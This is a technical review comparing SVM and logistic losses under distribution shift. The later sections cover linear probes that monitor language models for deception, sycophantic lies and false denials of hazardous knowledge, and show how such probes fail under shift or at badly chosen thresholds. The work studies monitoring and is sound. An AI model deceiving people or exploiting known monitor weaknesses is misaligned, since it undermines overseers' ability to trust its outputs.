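The nine losses Kornblith and colleagues tested were ordinary softmax cross-entropy, five modifications that smooth its labels or restrain its scores, features or final weights, and three other losses. The other three were sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question; squared error; and cosine softmax, which uses the angles described above without the constant a. None of the nine was a hinge loss, and the study explicitly left out softmax losses with an added margin.

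An appendix to *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* gives the ImageNet-C results in the table. The ImageNet-C error score is relative to an older network, which scores 100. The last two columns are averages over the eight new datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Class separation | New tasks, frozen features | New tasks, whole network retrained |
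|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 75.9 | 0.35 | 76.0% | 86.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 74.6 | 0.43 | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 72.5 | 0.64 | 65.8% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 74.6 | 0.85 | 48.3% | 85.6% |

Of the nine losses, cosine softmax performed best on corrupted images but second worst on new tasks with frozen features. Its accuracy at identifying car models was 36.7 per cent, compared with 60.3 for ordinary cross-entropy. Robustness to corruption therefore does not show that a network's features will be useful for new classes. The difference in accuracy nearly vanished when the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, because the choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which retraining changes anyway.

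Kornblith and colleagues explain the result by class separation, which is one minus the ratio of the average distance between features of the same class to the average distance between all features. A high value means that images of the same class have very similar features. High separation helps with ImageNet's own classes but discards differences within them that another task may need. As evidence, they varied only the scale of the scores in cosine softmax. As class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6 per cent, while accuracy at classifying car models fell from 38.6 to 25.7 per cent.

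Class separation differs from margin because it is a ratio of averages that does not depend on the decision boundary, while a dataset's margin depends on the example closest to that boundary. The experiments therefore do not show that maximum-margin training harms transfer, but they make such harm plausible for losses that widen the feature margin by compressing each class. More direct evidence comes from work on learning new classes from a few examples, which Kornblith and colleagues also discuss. One group found that adding a negative margin to cosine softmax, which makes the training task easier, lowered class separation and improved accuracy on the new classes. But another group found that regularisation which increased class separation also improved accuracy in this kind of task.

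## Direct comparisons of SVMs and cross-entropy classifiers on shifted data

Most of the experiments with neural networks changed the features along with the loss, so they cannot isolate the effect of the loss. It is cleaner to train an SVM and a logistic regression on the same fixed features and test both on data from a different distribution.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both classifiers need the same inputs in the same units, because rescaling a feature can move the maximum-margin boundary. They should also treat the offset the same way. Researchers should choose every setting without looking at the shifted test data and put equal effort into tuning each method.

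Giving both methods the same penalty is not enough for a fair comparison. For example, suppose class +1 has examples at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and class −1 has examples at (−3, −1) and (−1, 1). The direction between the class means is (1, 0), and the maximum-margin direction, (1, −1), is 45 degrees from it. The table shows the angle between the mean-difference direction and the weight vector that minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)||w||².

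| Penalty λ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0° | 1° |
| 3 | 15° | 4° |
| 1 | 45° | 9° |
| 0.01 | 45° | 30° |
| 0.0001 | 45° | 36° |

A strong penalty keeps the weights so small that every score margin is close to zero. All examples then influence the weights about equally, and both losses give the mean-difference direction. With a weak penalty, both losses approach the maximum-margin direction, although the logistic loss does so slowly. At λ = 1 the hinge and logistic directions are 36 degrees apart, and a researcher who tried only that value might attribute to the hinge loss a difference that better tuning would mostly remove.

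Many studies report AUROC, but a fair comparison also needs the accuracy at a threshold fixed before the shift. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of class +1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of class −1. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends on the direction of w but not on the offset b, so it does not show whether a boundary is too close to one class. In the earlier example with classes at 0 and 10, the boundaries at 1 and 5 both have an AUROC of 1. When every reading rises by 2, both still have an AUROC of 1, but only the boundary at 5 still classifies every example correctly.

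### Photographs from new sources

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 trained models, including SVMs. On CIFAR-10 they trained logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests, many convolutional networks, and SVMs with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels. They fitted the SVMs and logistic regression to the same pixel values, scaled to zero mean and unit variance, and tried a range of penalties for each.

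They then tested the models on images from other datasets. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are attempts to recreate the original CIFAR-10 test set, but small differences from the original lower a standard network's accuracy by 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10.1. The CINIC-10 and STL-10 test images come from ImageNet.

When Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the points lay almost on a straight line. Before plotting, they converted each accuracy to the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

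| New test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |

The classical methods fell on the same line as the networks, so SVMs and logistic regression both did about as well on the new images as their ordinary accuracy predicted. If the hinge loss helped or hurt under these shifts, it did so mainly by changing ordinary accuracy.

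However, each line was fitted to all the models together, which could hide a small advantage for one loss. If the transformed accuracies on the new images had a standard deviation of 0.6, an R² of 0.995 would mean that models typically fell about 0.04 from the line, which is 1.7 percentage points for a model with an accuracy near 50 per cent.

Training a network for longer moved it along the line, not above it. Lyu and Li had found that longer training moved the boundary of their MNIST networks farther from the images. If this also happened here, the extra distance gave no protection beyond what the higher ordinary accuracy predicted. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern with satellite photographs. They trained models, again including classical ones, on photographs from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on photographs from 2016 to 2018, and the line had an R² of 0.984.

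Random noise on the pixels was an exception, and there is reason to expect margins to matter in that case. Suppose the noise is independent for each pixel, with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, it changes an example's distance to the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, whatever the boundary's direction. A correctly classified example at distance γ therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−γ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16 per cent when γ = σ and 2 per cent when γ = 2σ.

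Two classifiers with the same accuracy on clean images can therefore differ greatly under noise. In Miller and colleagues' theoretical model, the weaker correlation comes from the covariance of the shift. Their main analysis does not separate SVMs from logistic regression, though comparing the two would be especially informative for this kind of noise.

The models differed even more on tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on hospitals in the training data had accuracies from about 50 to 95 per cent on the new one. That experiment compared neural networks and random-feature models, so it gives no evidence about SVMs.

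Different training data did lift some models above the line. Two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, did better on several variants of ImageNet than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs, despite the extra data.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares a standard neural network and three kinds of boosted decision trees with specialised tabular networks and robust training methods, but it does not compare hinge loss with logistic loss. In tables of personal data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes as well as the inputs, and no margin can solve that problem. For example, people with the same job and education may earn more in one state than in another.

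### The argument for the mean-difference probe

Each layer of a large language model turns a text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations, for example to tell whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use probes to monitor models for deception. Probes are well suited to comparing losses because the language model stays fixed, so different probes can use the same features.

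Activations often have more coordinates than there are training examples, so the training data are usually separable. Soudry and colleagues' theorem then implies little difference between an SVM and logistic regression without a penalty, if training runs long enough.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues that this shared direction can be the wrong one. If a model represents truth along one direction and an independently varying feature along another, and the two directions are not orthogonal, a maximum-margin classifier turns away from the truth direction to cancel the other feature's influence.

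The proposed alternative is the mean-difference probe, whose weight vector is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The other feature has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

The four points in the penalty example fit this description. Let truth t and the other feature f each be +1 or −1, and let the activation be t(2, 0) + f(1, 1).

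| | Maximum margin | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weight direction | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Geometric margin | 1.41 | 1 |
| Predictions after f grows from ±1 to ±3 | All right | Half wrong |
| Predictions after the second coordinate rises by 3 | Half wrong | All right |

The maximum-margin score does not depend on f, so f can grow without causing errors. But the score does depend on the second coordinate, which the mean-difference probe ignores, so which probe is better depends on the shift.

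The mean difference has a clearer advantage in steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Adding (4, 0) turns the average false statement into the average true one without changing f. Adding (2, −2) changes the maximum-margin score by the same amount relative to its two class averages. This also turns t from −1 into +1, but it lowers f by 2.

The argument depends on f being independent of truth. If f agreed with t in 90 per cent of the training statements, the mean difference would point along (2.8, 0.8), so the probe would partly measure f. The maximum-margin direction would stay the same as long as all four combinations of t and f occurred. The mean-difference probe therefore does not always protect against shortcuts.

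Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by training on statements together with their opposites. Among affirmative statements about cities, the true ones pair a city with a country closely associated with it, but among negated statements, the false ones do. Training on both removes most of this correlation, and it improved accuracy on other datasets.

They also recommend a different probe for new data from the training distribution. This probe multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which tilts the boundary to cancel the other feature. They proved that with unlimited data and equal covariances in the two classes, it has the same direction as logistic regression. The case for using the mean difference without this correction is therefore specific to shifts and steering.

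### Detecting and steering

Marks and Tegmark tested probes for Llama 2 models on datasets the probes weren't trained on. They found that the mean-difference probe was less accurate than logistic regression for the 7-billion-parameter model, but about equally accurate for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Steering produced larger differences. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then used them to change whether the model labeled Spanish–English translations true or false. In the table of their results, 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as replacing a false statement with a true one, or the reverse.

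| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 13 billion parameters | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion parameters | False to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 70 billion parameters | True to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Across four training sets of true and false statements, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. This supports their argument but does not directly test the maximum-margin direction, because they did not train an SVM and a logistic probe may stop well short of that direction.

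A strong effect on the output also does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark trained another mean-difference probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, without any labels for truth. On the smaller of the two models in the table, the probe's direction still had an effect of 0.70 when changing false to true.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested whether logistic regression is generally better for detection and the mean difference for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. They attribute the reversal partly to the data. They also standardised the activations for logistic regression but used raw projections for the mean difference, so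 their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### SVM and logistic probes for truth

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear SVM, logistic regression, a mean-difference probe and a small neural network on the same activations. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements about animals, so this ordinary test showed no difference between them.

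For a harder test, they trained the probes on affirmative statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested them on the negated versions, whose labels are reversed. They did this for six topics and eight versions of Llama, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on every topic. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the differences between the probes were negligible.

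Bao and colleagues concluded that, for capable models, the language model matters more than the design of the probe. The evidence supports this for the direction of the boundary but doesn't show where the boundary should be along that direction, because the word "not" could shift the activations of true and false statements alike without changing the AUROC.

They next trained the probes on all the single statements, including negated ones, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes did better than chance on every topic, and they did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics.

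The same probes also worked on question answering. One test used 50 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with one right and one wrong answer per question. Another used the model's own answers to trivia questions. The SVM did best on both AUROC and calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of correct answers. Bao and colleagues suggested that the SVM identified the geometry of truth more accurately and also benefited from Platt scaling.

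Platt scaling turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to held-out training data. It can greatly improve calibration, and only the SVM received it. The SVM's better calibration is therefore not evidence for the hinge loss. A single increasing curve cannot change the order of the scores, so the scaling is a less likely explanation for the higher AUROC. (Averaging several classifiers during cross-validation could still change the order a little.)

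The SVM was also far from a pure maximum-margin classifier. Bao and colleagues used a version with a setting called ν in place of the usual price of a violation. Up to scale, its weight vector is

w = Σ αₙyₙxₙ, where 0 ≤ αₙ ≤ 1/N and the αₙ add up to at least ν.

They set ν to 0.5, so at least half of the N training examples must have a coefficient above zero. If ν were 1 and the classes were equal in size, every coefficient would be 1/N, and the SVM would have exactly the same direction as the mean-difference probe. With ν = 0.5, the SVM generally lies between that probe and the maximum-margin classifier. The SVM's success on question answering could come from averaging over many examples instead of a wide margin.

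There is little direct evidence comparing hinge and logistic loss under natural shifts. Miller et al. and Bao et al. trained both SVMs and logistic regression, but neither group changed only the loss while matching the effective strength of the penalty. The 2026 probe studies discussed here do not include SVMs. They mostly compare logistic regression with the mean difference, or vary the training data.

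### When training data matter more than the probe

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on MMLU questions generally had a lower AUROC on other MMLU questions than probes trained on simple factual statements did.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect deception, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each of several training choices explained. Each training example contained an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the start of a factual statement. The probes had to identify which instruction the model had received.

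| Choice | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% |
| Selection of words from the response | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

With Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent. These shares depend partly on how widely each choice varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 alternative pairs of instructions, for example, but tried only three layers of Gemma. Every probe used logistic regression, so the study cannot show how much the choice of loss would have explained.

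The instructions also had a large absolute effect. On a test where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. These gains are optimistic because the researchers picked the best instructions for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance on a small validation set, the average over ten tests rose only from 0.689 to 0.721, compared with 0.797 for the best choice in hindsight.

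*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well linear probes transfer between different kinds of truth. It used logistic regression rather than the mean difference or linear discriminant analysis because logistic regression gave the best results across domains. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a test where the user had asked the model to be dishonest. A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the limits of a linear boundary did not cause the failure.

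They also found a close connection between transfer and the similarity of two probes. For weight vectors w_A and w_B, their measure is

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It gives no weight to directions in which the data do not vary. In the four-point example, the ordinary cosine between the maximum-margin and mean-difference directions is 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of 0.89. Two probes can therefore have quite different weights and still make similar predictions.

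Across pairs of datasets, this correlation explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The correlation is of limited use for predicting failures because w_B is a probe trained on the test domain. Such probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own domain, so measuring agreement with them is close to measuring performance on that domain directly.

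Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a more extreme failure. They trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on a model that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. At the earlier of two layers, logistic regression and the mean-difference probe both had an AUROC of 0.14. Reversing the sign of either score would have given 0.86. The probes' direction carried information about these lies, but its relation to lying was reversed, which a wider margin on the training data could not have corrected.

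Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option. This does not necessarily contradict Ying and colleagues, who had success with joint training. Their joint probe had seen examples from every test domain, while the mixture came from a separate dataset. More varied training data may help mainly when it includes the kind of case the probe will later face.

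In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated several kinds of shift. They trained logistic probes on four language models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions from the MedQA collection.

| What changed after training | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
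| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Question collection: MMLU's medical subjects | 0.12 |
| Question collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Question format did not explain the large fall on MedMCQA. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of MedQA, the AUROC went from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect that the way the exam's wrong answers are written caused the fall, but they did not test this.

The result for writing style does not meet one requirement for a fair test, because the researchers reported the layer that did best on each style's own test set. This amounts to tuning on the shifted data. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average fall ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

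The mean-difference probe's AUROC fell somewhat less when the style changed, by 0.075 on average. On clinical notes, the style that differed most from the training text, its AUROC was 0.070 higher than logistic regression's. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe's penalty made it fit the textbook style too closely. This is doubtful, because a stronger penalty turns the logistic direction towards the mean difference, as in the four-point example. The tilt that Marks and Tegmark described is a more plausible explanation, although nobody has tested it on these data.

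Covering more styles in training helped too. An equal mix of all four, with the same number of facts, raised the AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles by an average of 0.061. The gap between the two exam collections, 0.21 and 0.12, was also larger than the difference between the two probes.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, so the choice of threshold matters as much as how well the scores rank inputs. In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, models chose false answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts. At the earlier layer, logistic regression and the mean-difference probe had similar AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. But with the threshold at a probability of 0.5, logistic regression caught 96 per cent of the lies and the mean-difference probe caught none.

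This does not make logistic regression the better detector, because a probe that flagged every answer would also catch all the lies. An AUROC of 0.64 implies that a threshold this sensitive also produces many false alarms. The two methods score on different scales, and Bajwa and Poesio warn that their thresholds are not comparable. Setting each threshold on separate data from the training distribution would make the comparison fairer.

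Even then, the best threshold can change with writing style. For one of the language models that Mishra and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. The ranking was much more stable across styles than the position of the boundary.

The SVM probe of Bao and colleagues also had trouble with its threshold, despite its Platt scaling. They used it to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, keeping those with a predicted probability above 0.5. Of all the answers, 55.29 per cent were correct. The probe kept 80.26 per cent of them, and 64.06 per cent of those were correct, so it kept about 93 per cent of the correct answers but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones. A higher threshold would have removed more wrong answers but also some correct ones. Bao and colleagues ran this test only with the SVM, so it is unknown whether a logistic probe with the same scaling would have placed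 its boundary better.
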